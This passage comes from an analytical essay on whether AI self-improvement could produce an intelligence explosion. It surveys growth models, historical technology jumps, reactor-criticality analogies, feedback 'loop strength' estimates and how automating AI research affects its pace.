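- **Resources and physics set limits.** New chip factories take time, money and energy, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.
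- **Computation brings smaller gains than its growth suggests.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad adds that claims of such extraordinary growth need correspondingly strong evidence, and that arguments like Chalmers's don't provide it.

These are good reasons to doubt growth across many orders of magnitude, but weaker reasons to doubt that any abrupt speed-up will happen. Thorstad grants that falling returns may not seriously hinder progress a little beyond current knowledge, and a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would be enormous even if research never got any faster than that.

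The comparison between computation and intelligence also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Thorstad cited a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponentially more computation brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds by about ten, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially. The length of software tasks that models can complete has since become a candidate, though it measures one kind of work rather than intelligence in general.

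Evidence from evolution also counts against the most pessimistic view, that each equal step in intelligence needs many times more hardware. The human brain has only four times the hardware of the chimpanzee's. Neither argument establishes the level at which an AI's returns would change.

### How often technologies jump

How strong the evidence for a threshold needs to be depends partly on how often progress in other technologies has jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 case studies, including ships, bridges, explosives and chess programs. AI Impacts chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps, so how often it found them is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

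They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years, called those of more than a hundred "large", and judged separately whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from the earlier trend.

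They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events accounted for them. Grace's (2020) summary of the results adds five events that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress.

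Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. By the same measure, the first transatlantic telegraph cable brought 2,085 years of progress in message speed, and a new superconducting material in 1987 brought 140 years in the temperature at which superconductors work. In AI, the best chess programs' ratings contained no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, did not cause a jump of that size either, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

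Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others:

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | Total book production | 8 | 1 | 1 |

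This pattern fits Christiano's reply about chimpanzees. A single feature can jump because few people are trying to maximise it, while performance at the job people care about tends to improve more steadily. But six performance trends are weak evidence. The most relevant trends for a capability threshold would be in AI's performance at AI research, which nobody was tracking in 2020.

Whether researchers find a jump can depend on the curve they expect. AI Impacts finds eleven jumps in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships between 1637 and 1876 if it assumes linear or exponential growth, but none if it assumes faster-than-exponential growth. The *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the faster one.

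In a few cases the pace of progress changed as well as the level. Before 1956, the airspeed record had risen by about 16 mph a year. In 1956, one flight brought 19 years of progress at once, and the record then rose by about 129 mph a year. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43.

AI Impacts' scale is also very demanding for a field that moves as fast as AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or roughly a billionfold increase. An overnight eightfold increase would astonish researchers, but it would count as a jump of only one year.

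### Sudden abilities in language models

Some researchers thought that language models were already crossing thresholds. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are present in larger models but not in smaller ones. As model size increases, test scores stay near zero over a wide range and then rise sharply. Thorstad calls emergence a genuine phenomenon, but sees no argument yet that it will lead to superintelligence.

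In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and counts it as right only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The model has improved steadily, but its test score makes it look as if it has suddenly gained a new ability. A score that gave credit for each correct digit would show no jump.

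The jump still matters. One wrong line can stop a program from running, and one false step invalidates a proof. If a research project has a hundred steps and any uncorrected error ruins the result, a system that is 95% reliable on each step will succeed less than 1% of the time. At 99% reliability it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. So a modest gain in reliability could turn a system that almost never finishes such a project into one that usually does, even though nothing in the model changed abruptly.

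But the level at which this happens depends on the length of the project. Shorter projects become possible before longer ones, and a system that can find its own mistakes needs less reliability at each step. The task-length trend that Anthropic reported in 2026 is consistent with this. Individual tasks go from out of reach to routine, while the longest task that models can manage keeps growing. Many small thresholds at different task lengths can add up to a fairly smooth curve.

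An ability can also rise quickly without self-improvement. Yudkowsky gave Go-playing programs as an example in a 2017 exchange quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. Fast progress at one skill is therefore not a sign that a system has reached the level from which it can keep improving itself.

### One level or many skills

Computer science has one sharp threshold of generality. Given enough time and memory, a machine that can follow a few simple kinds of instruction can carry out any computation that any other computer can. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, minds cross a similar threshold when they reach the human level. They can then think about anything, and there is no higher level.

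Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to equate this threshold with useful intelligence. An immortal person who could not understand linear algebra could still use pencil and paper to simulate a machine that does. The person would get correct answers without understanding them, but would take an absurdly long time. Even an immortal mouse would be over the threshold. For AI research, what a system can do in a reasonable time matters more than what it could do in principle.

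No single number describes the intelligence of current models. They far exceed people at some research tasks and trail them at others, and their abilities don't improve together as a child's do. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this, noting that an AI could be good enough at computer science to start an intelligence explosion while still being poor at persuading people. But AI research itself consists of many different tasks, so a model's abilities can be uneven there too.

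An AI can be above the human level by one measure and below it by another. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and half choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI does the coding ten times as fast and the rest half as fast, with equally good results. Its average speed across the two skills is more than five times the researcher's, but it would take 5% longer to do the whole project alone, because its slower half takes as long as the researcher's entire project. If the researcher keeps that half and the AI does the coding, the project takes 55% of the original time. The AI's effect on the pace of research therefore depends on who chooses and interprets the experiments.

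## When is the feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating?

A nuclear reactor has a threshold that physicists can calculate in advance and then measure. It is the point where k, the average number of successors per neutron, reaches 1.

In 1950 Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles, as nuclear reactors were then called. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them leads on average to less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical, so one idea may lead to others, and those to more, until they form a whole theory. Turing thought animals' minds were clearly subcritical and asked whether a machine could be supercritical, though he admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

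A supercritical mind in Turing's sense could keep producing ideas without improving its ability to produce them. In recursive self-improvement, the new ideas are improvements to AI, and each one has to help enough with finding the next to make up for improvements getting harder to find.

### The first reactor

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, used the Chicago pile of 1942 to show that a regular, repeating process can still change its behaviour abruptly. The last control rod absorbed neutrons, and Fermi's team drew it out a little at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the final step Fermi predicted that the count would keep climbing, and it did.

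Yudkowsky stresses how little separates a k of 0.9994 from a k of 1.0006. At 0.9994, a steady trickle of stray neutrons builds up to about 1,700 times its own size and then levels off. At 1.0006, the count keeps growing indefinitely, but slowly, doubling about every 1,155 neutron generations.

The historical figures hold up. The Nuclear Museum also gives k as 1.0006. If the neutron count doubled every two minutes, each generation took about a tenth of a second on average. The average is that long only because about 0.65% of the neutrons are late, taking roughly ten to fifteen seconds to appear.

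Accounts differ on how long the reaction ran. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the reaction keeps doubling for 28 minutes and grows about 16,000-fold. According to Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015), the pile was critical for only 4.5 minutes, in which the reaction would have grown less than fivefold at the same pace. UChicago News reports that the team took 28 minutes to achieve the reaction and that witnesses found it slow and quiet.

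The pile also had a second threshold, at a k of about 1.0065, where the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons and can explode. Fermi took the pile less than a tenth of the way from the first threshold to the second.

Yudkowsky called the analogy with AI inexact, because a programmer can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code and has to find a new one each time. Readers of the essay also pointed out that Fermi had a precise mechanism and made a numerical prediction from it, whereas Yudkowsky had not yet produced a mathematical model of self-improving AI. Economists have since produced several such models, but they still don't have measurements anywhere near as good as Fermi's.

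### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In it, the speed of algorithmic improvement depends on research effort and on the algorithmic efficiency already achieved. Past progress may help researchers by giving them better tools and ideas to build on, or hinder them by using up the easy discoveries.

Economists measure such effects with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and its algorithms then improve 0.7% faster, the elasticity is 0.7. If the elasticity stays at 0.7, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, since 2^0.7 is about 1.6.

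Suppose the number of researchers is constant, and efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a year. The table shows what happens when efficiency reaches 200, depending on how strongly efficiency affects the speed of improvement.

| Elasticity | Yearly gain at 100 | Yearly gain at 200 | Growth rate at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 14.1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 28.3 | 14.1% |

Every row has positive feedback, because the yearly gain is larger at 200 than at 100. But in the first row the gain less than doubles while the level doubles, so percentage growth slows. The threshold is therefore 1, not 0. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates well below 1 for industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

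AI ability adds a second path. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same chips, and a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. To find the strength of this path, we multiply the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises AI ability by 2%, and that 1% more ability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.2%. Through AI, then, 1% more efficiency speeds up research by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4%. If past progress also has a direct effect of 0.5%, the total is 0.9%:

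loop strength = 0.5 + (2 × 0.2) = 0.9

*Loop strength* is therefore the percentage rise in the speed of algorithmic improvement from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, counting every path. Any further path adds its own product to the sum. A modest change in one link can push loop strength past 1. If the next models were more useful to researchers, so that the 0.2 became 0.3, loop strength would be 1.1. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, loop strength is still below 1 but rising.

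The result doesn't depend on the scale we choose for AI ability, which is fortunate because there is no agreed scale. If we squared all the ability scores, 1% more efficiency would raise ability by 4% instead of 2%, but each 1% gain in ability would help research half as much, so the product of the two effects would still be 0.4.

The scale used to measure progress does matter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares a quantity with its logarithm. If the quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. The elasticity is then 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second, even though both describe the same growth. So a claim that the loop strength is above 1 means little unless we know which measure of progress it uses.

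### Below, at and above 1

The growth rate is the yearly gain divided by the level. When the level rises by 1%, the yearly gain rises by a percentage equal to the loop strength, so the growth rate changes by roughly that percentage minus 1%. At a loop strength of 0.9, every 1% of progress lowers the growth rate by about 0.1%. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, so growth is exponential. At 1.1, every 1% of progress raises the growth rate by about 0.1%, and acceleration continues without any more researchers or chips.

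Good's conclusion can fail even if machines do all the research. Suppose they work in a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. When they double algorithmic efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers. Ord describes two effects that reduce the benefit. Twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The remaining improvements are also harder to find.

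Suppose the doubled workforce gets 1.5 times as much done, but each further percentage gain now takes twice as much work. The growth rate falls to 1.5/2, or 75%, of what it was, and it falls by another quarter at the next doubling. The machines keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If each doubling made further gains only 1.25 times as hard, the growth rate would instead rise by 20% with every doubling.

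This calculation may understate what the machines could do. Ord points out that it includes only how many machines the chips can run, and that the machines might also make themselves more intelligent. That would add another path to the feedback loop, with its own diminishing returns.

A simple equation shows how much the loop strength matters over time. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, starting at 1, and let p be a constant loop strength:

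dA/dt = A^p

The solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5 when p is 0.8, the exponential A = e^t when p is 1, and A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5 when p is 1.2.

| Loop strength p | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 98 | 3,125 |

If efficiency starts out tripling every year, one unit of time is about eleven months. After eleven months, efficiency is 2.5 in the first row and 3.1 in the last. Nobody could reliably tell these apart with current data, since the estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Less than three years later, efficiency in the last row is about 165 times as high as in the first, and the last row reaches infinity at t = 5.

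The difference takes even longer to appear closer to the threshold. With p at 0.99 and 1.01, A is 2.70 and 2.73 at t = 1, and 51 and 59 at t = 4. The proportional growth rate is falling in the first case and rising in the second, but after a roughly fiftyfold increase the two values are still less than 20% apart. Someone watching the curve would not notice the threshold being crossed, even though it is sharp in the equation.

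A measured loop strength above 1 is also a weaker guide to the distant future than the equation implies, because p may change. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, whose loop strength is 1 + 1/log A. This is always above 1 but approaches 1 as A grows. Growth accelerates forever, yet A is finite at every date. Ord therefore treats a measurement above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it, particularly since small differences near the threshold matter greatly and the measurements are very noisy. He also shows that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time for one turn of the loop shrinks towards zero.

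### What happens to one extra improvement

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closer to the reactor by asking what becomes of a small extra improvement. It speeds up later research, but it also leaves less easy work to do. Burtsev compares the two effects in a *reproduction number*:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the speed-up that the improvement could bring to later research, and χ is the fraction of that speed-up that survives testing, training and deployment and so reaches the next system. The *hardening rate* σ measures how much more difficult further progress becomes. When the feedback strength is above 1, the extra improvement leads to later improvements that add up to more than its own size, so its effect grows, while below 1 its effect fades.

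Suppose that a 1% gain could speed up later research by 0.8%, that half of this speedup survives, and that the same gain slows research by 0.5% by using up easy ideas. R is then 0.5 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.8. This is the same situation as the loop strength of 0.9 above, where AI contributed 0.4 and the direct effect of 0.5 was 0.5 short of 1. If AI's contribution rises to 0.6, the loop strength becomes 1.1 and R becomes 1.2. The two measures usually differ, but they pass 1 at the same moment.

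In Burtsev's version, the reactor comparison holds only for the effect of an extra improvement. When R is below 1, that effect dies out, as chain reactions do in a pile with k below 1, but AI research as a whole continues to advance.

No particular level of intelligence corresponds to an R of 1. Two companies could have identical models, with a at 0.8 and σ at 0.5, but very different values of R. If the first tests and adopts AI-made improvements well enough to keep 90% of the potential gain, its R is 1.44. If the second loses 70% of the potential gain to failed tests, slow reviews and incompatible code, its R is only 0.48. This could be true even if the first company still employs many people to check the work and the second has automated nearly everything. The same AI can therefore be above the feedback threshold in one organisation and below it in another, which is a serious problem for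 the idea of a capability threshold.

Fast progress isn't a sign of having crossed the threshold either. In Burtsev's simplest model, a company that doubles its research effort by hiring people and buying chips makes progress twice as fast without changing R. Feedback can also be valuable when it is far too weak to sustain acceleration, as Burtsev's simulations show.

The simulations assume a fixed limit to what the current approach to AI can achieve. Burtsev places AGI, meaning broad human-level competence, at 50% of that limit and ASI, which is far more capable, at 80%. He set the timescale so that AGI takes 24 years without feedback, a figure taken from expert surveys. The dates and feedback strengths are not forecasts. The highest value of R in each row follows from Burtsev's formula.

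| Potential feedback a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row R never comes near 1, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the third row R starts at 0.75 and rises because a growing share of the potential gain survives. It passes the feedback threshold of 1 when AI is about a tenth of the way to the limit and drops below it again at about three-tenths. When AGI arrives, which is when many people expect self-improvement to begin, R is back to roughly 0.75.

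Like the pile, the system changes slowly just after R passes 1. An extra improvement multiplies at a rate roughly proportional to how far R is above 1. Suppose that hardening alone would shrink a lead in ability by 20% a year, that R is 1.1, and that improvements take six months to result in faster research. By Burtsev's formula, the lead grows by less than 2% a year and takes almost forty years to double. Much faster research or a much higher R would shorten the doubling time, but nobody would notice the crossing itself.

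R eventually falls because Burtsev assumes a fixed limit. As AI approaches it, further gains become harder to find, and AI's help with research does not grow enough to compensate. A new architecture or training method could move the limit outwards and raise R above 1 again, so there might be several episodes of acceleration with slower periods between them. We can't use the simulations to predict how soon the first episode would end, because nobody knows how far away the limit is.

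Feedback can also run through money. A more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data, which make the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes these economic paths by starting with the same ratio as R and adding a term for each path. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1, so if R is 0.8, the economic paths have to contribute more than 0.2. These paths already operate in AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger ones to be slower than the loop through algorithms. Improvements can also spread between companies, and Burtsev finds that a network of companies may exceed 1 even when no single company does.

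### Growth spurts and low ceilings

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which the loop strength rises above 1 for a while and then falls, because AI will probably help some parts of model development much more than others. They expect the biggest gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

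Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two necessary processes, and that AI improves only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total to 55 units, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. The total stays above 50 however good the second process becomes, so overall efficiency can't quite double.

Further improvements to the second process matter less as its share of the cost shrinks. At first, it accounts for half the cost, so a 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, it accounts for only 5 units out of 55, and another 1% raises overall efficiency by about 0.09%. After the hundredfold improvement, another 1% adds only about 0.01%. AI may be getting better at its part of the work faster than ever, but those gains now barely improve overall efficiency.

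The spurt has a lasting benefit, because models remain cheaper to train, but growth then slows again. It could speed up again if AI learned to improve the first process too. Whether a spurt becomes sustained acceleration therefore depends on how quickly AI becomes useful for the parts of the work that are slowing down the rest.

A shortage of compute could create a different kind of ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the new methods therefore help mainly when developers have a lot of compute. In an extreme version, ability is training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to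 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

If AI development works like that, research on algorithms alone can't sustain acceleration for long. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for Gundlach's finding, which is that developers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have looked for different methods, and might have found them. It's hard to tell the two explanations apart using past data, because compute was growing throughout.

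Other shortages could weaken the loop in the same way. Researchers may need more experiments to test AI's growing number of ideas, more compute to run the AI, or more high-quality data to train it on. A shortage matters less if something else can replace the scarce input. If better AI can design more informative experiments, for example, a laboratory may need fewer of them.

Two of the researchers who built the model considered these possibilities in a note for METR. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the possibilities, and could not rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts.

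### When only some abilities accelerate

An AI that speeds up research on algorithms doesn't have to be good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from *broad* ability, which matters for the rest of the economy. Only narrow ability is part of the feedback loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in most jobs kept rising at its old pace.

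Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three. The first doubling adds 10 points to a measure of broad ability, the second adds 5 and the third adds 2.5. Broad ability then rises at a steady 10 points a year even though efficiency is growing faster and faster, so whether progress appears to accelerate depends on which of the two is measured.

This could happen if broad abilities depend on something that better algorithms don't provide, such as data about messy practical work. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited compute.

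Cunningham and colleagues expect even a narrow acceleration to extend well beyond AI laboratories, to other work that is easy to check, such as programming, games and much of mathematics. It might also become broad, because an AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but the model does not determine how long the two kinds of ability would stay separate.

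The difference also affects how we should interpret a measurement that shoots upwards. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task, this time becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%. The system might still be unable to do other kinds of task at all. An infinite value on a narrow scale may therefore be real but fairly ordinary.

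### Lambert's lossy loop

In March 2026 Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that self-improvement is real but "lossy". Models are becoming central to their own development, but the more agents and compute a company puts into a problem, the more of the effort goes into repetition and waste. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert's conditions for recursive self-improvement include a loop that loses no efficiency, which is stricter than the models require. If the potential gain from an improvement is three times the hardening, losing half of that gain still leaves R at 1.5. Losses prevent sustained acceleration only if they are large enough, so we need to look at where Lambert expects them to arise.

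The first source is that AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls the excitement during his doctoral studies about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of AI models, and says it never changed his job.

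This fits the growth-spurt model well, because agents that perfect one component soon have little left to gain from it. Lambert's related point, that a model with a lower test error may not be more useful to its users, is a weaker objection to the feedback loop, because the loop needs models that are more useful to AI researchers. Other users affect it mainly through the revenue they bring in.

Lambert's second source of loss is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some can get more out of thirty or forty, but few can think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. If 300 agents achieve only twice as much as 30, the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of agents is about 0.3. In the laboratory run by machines, extra copies alone would then sustain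 acceleration only if each doubling of efficiency made further gains less than 1.23 times as hard.

That would be a demanding condition, but improvements in AI also make each agent better. A more capable agent might plan the work of the others, so the limit on how many tasks a person can think of may not be permanent. Lambert, however, expects AI models to run into the same problem soon enough. The models of feedback can't show whether the limit will last, because that depends on how good AI becomes at choosing research questions.

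The third source is competition inside companies for money and compute, which people will continue to allocate among projects. Lambert doesn't consider this a large obstacle, though he thinks it will never go away. In Burtsev's simplest model, a smaller budget slows progress without changing R. Company politics would lower R only if it kept useful improvements out of the next system.

Taken literally, Lambert's forecast of nearly linear progress is much stronger than the claim that feedback will stay below the threshold. With constant outside inputs, algorithmic efficiency grows linearly only if the loop strength is zero, meaning that better AI and past discoveries together bring no net increase in the speed of improvement. In the long run, efficiency grows with the square of time at a loop strength of 0.5 and with the fifth power at 0.8. But Lambert may mean progress in how capable the models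 seem to their users. If each tenfold rise in efficiency feels like an equal step, exponential growth feels linear, and the forecast is compatible with a loop strength of 1.

Lambert expects AI to automate most engineering and then the more routine research on models, but doubts that it will discover the next change of approach comparable to models that reason at length before answering. In Burtsev's model, a change of that kind moves the limit outwards and can raise R above 1 again. If AI cannot make such discoveries, each spurt of progress will slow down until a person makes the next one.

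## Does the change come when the last human task in AI research is automated?

If human work keeps limiting the pace of progress, as Lambert expects, the point at which it stops doing so looks like a natural threshold. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher describes a "bootstrapping level" beyond which human time, now a key constraint on progress, "will drop out". AI companies are aiming for this point. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI has met its September 2026 goal of having an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction. It is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

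Full automation could also greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. If efficiency kept improving at its current pace after full automation, the machine workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If historical estimates of the returns to research still held and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

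Calculations like this usually start at full automation because the equations are simpler without human labour. That choice of starting point is not evidence of whether the pace changes at that moment or has already been changing for years.

### The cliff at the end of the curve

Suppose AI does a share f of the work on a research project instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so research speeds up by a factor of

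1/(1 − f)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the tasks that are not automated limit how much research can speed up. If automated tasks take no time, research is twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. At 100%, the formula gives an infinite speedup.

Research speed doubles each time the human share halves, whether the share falls from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%. There is therefore no special value of f at which the rise begins, even though a chart of speed against f is nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. If the human share halves every year, speed doubles every year, and a chart of speed against time shows an ordinary exponential.

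The infinity comes from the assumption that AI works instantly. If AI works at 100 times human speed instead, the speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/100).

| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 91 |
| 100% | no limit | 100 |

In the right-hand column, automating the last 1% of the work doubles the pace of progress. That is a large gain for 1% of the work, but no larger than the gain from automating the first half.

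### People move, and tasks change

The formula also assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. In a laboratory with ten people on each of ten tasks, 90 people are free once AI takes over nine of the tasks. If none of them can do the tenth task, the ten people already on it work no faster than before, and research doesn't speed up. If all 90 join in and are just as good at it, the task goes ten times as fast, as the formula predicts. But they would probably get in each other's way. If doubling the number of people raises output by only 40%, ten times as many people get about three times as much done.

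Thomas Kwa's deliberately cautious forecast for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), assumes that everyone works on the tasks AI can't do yet. At 99% automation, each of those tasks gets a hundred times as much human labour. But extra labour has strongly diminishing returns in the model, so with the parameter ranges Kwa chose, a hundredfold increase makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast if compute stays the same.

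Automation in this model approaches 100% but never reaches it. The median run still passes 99% in 2032, and most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035, partly because the stock of chips keeps growing. So a few human tasks could remain indefinitely without preventing an enormous increase in research.

Companies can also skip tasks. Suppose human code review is the last 10% of the work, so research can go at most ten times as fast. If the company decides to review only the riskiest fifth of its code, the human share falls to 2% and the limit rises to fifty times, even though the AI hasn't improved. More errors will go undetected, and some of them will slow the company down later. Faster work also creates new human tasks. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and that reviewing code has become a bottleneck because there is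 so much more of it.

It's therefore hard to say what f is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when its model Claude "led" 26% of research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. With f at 26%, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.35, and with f at 90% it gives 10. Neither is a good estimate, because supervising takes time and collaborating takes more. According to Chan and colleagues, the share Claude led was 1% in March. The pace of progress need not rise as quickly as that share.

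### Substitutes and complements

One remaining task can hold up the rest less if more of another input can make up for it. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. They measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. The table shows how output changes when one of two equally important inputs grows while the other stays at 1.

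| Elasticity of substitution | Growing input at 1 | Growing input at 100 | Growing input unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| Infinite | 1 | 50.5 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1 and one input is fixed, output has a ceiling however much the other grows. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the elasticity between machines and human labour as a whole at 1 or below in today's economy, so the scarcer input limits growth.

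Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what this means for automation in a 2017 paper that Cunningham and colleagues regard as the foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement. If tasks are complements, those that machines do well become cheap, and those that machines can't do make up a growing share of costs, which economists call the Baumol effect. Eventually the slow tasks determine how fast the whole economy grows, which is why the three economists stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

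Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same approach to AI research but finds that acceleration can sustain itself while people still have tasks to do. Suppose that all the staff work on human-only tasks and that machine labour is unlimited everywhere else. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, research can rise to at most 1/(1 − f) times its original level, where f is the share of tasks automated. If the elasticity is 0.5, the limit is the square of that. Automating half the tasks then allows four times as much research, because staff can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, which doubles output, and the abundance of automated work doubles it again. Automating 90% of tasks allows a hundred times as much. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough, the limit can rise faster than research gets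 harder, even if that share never reaches zero.

Machine labour also has to grow, however. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and the AI doesn't become more efficient, automating more tasks only spreads the same machine labour more thinly. Suppose the chips can do 99 times as much research work as the staff. Once AI can do 99% of the tasks, every task gets the same amount of labour, and the laboratory does 100 times as much research as the staff could do alone. Automating the last 1% then leaves output unchanged, because the total supply of labour is the same.

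Self-sustaining acceleration requires both the limit set by human tasks and the supply of machine labour to grow faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the human limit (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for machine labour (range 0.45 to 2.52), both highly uncertain. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Machine labour is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

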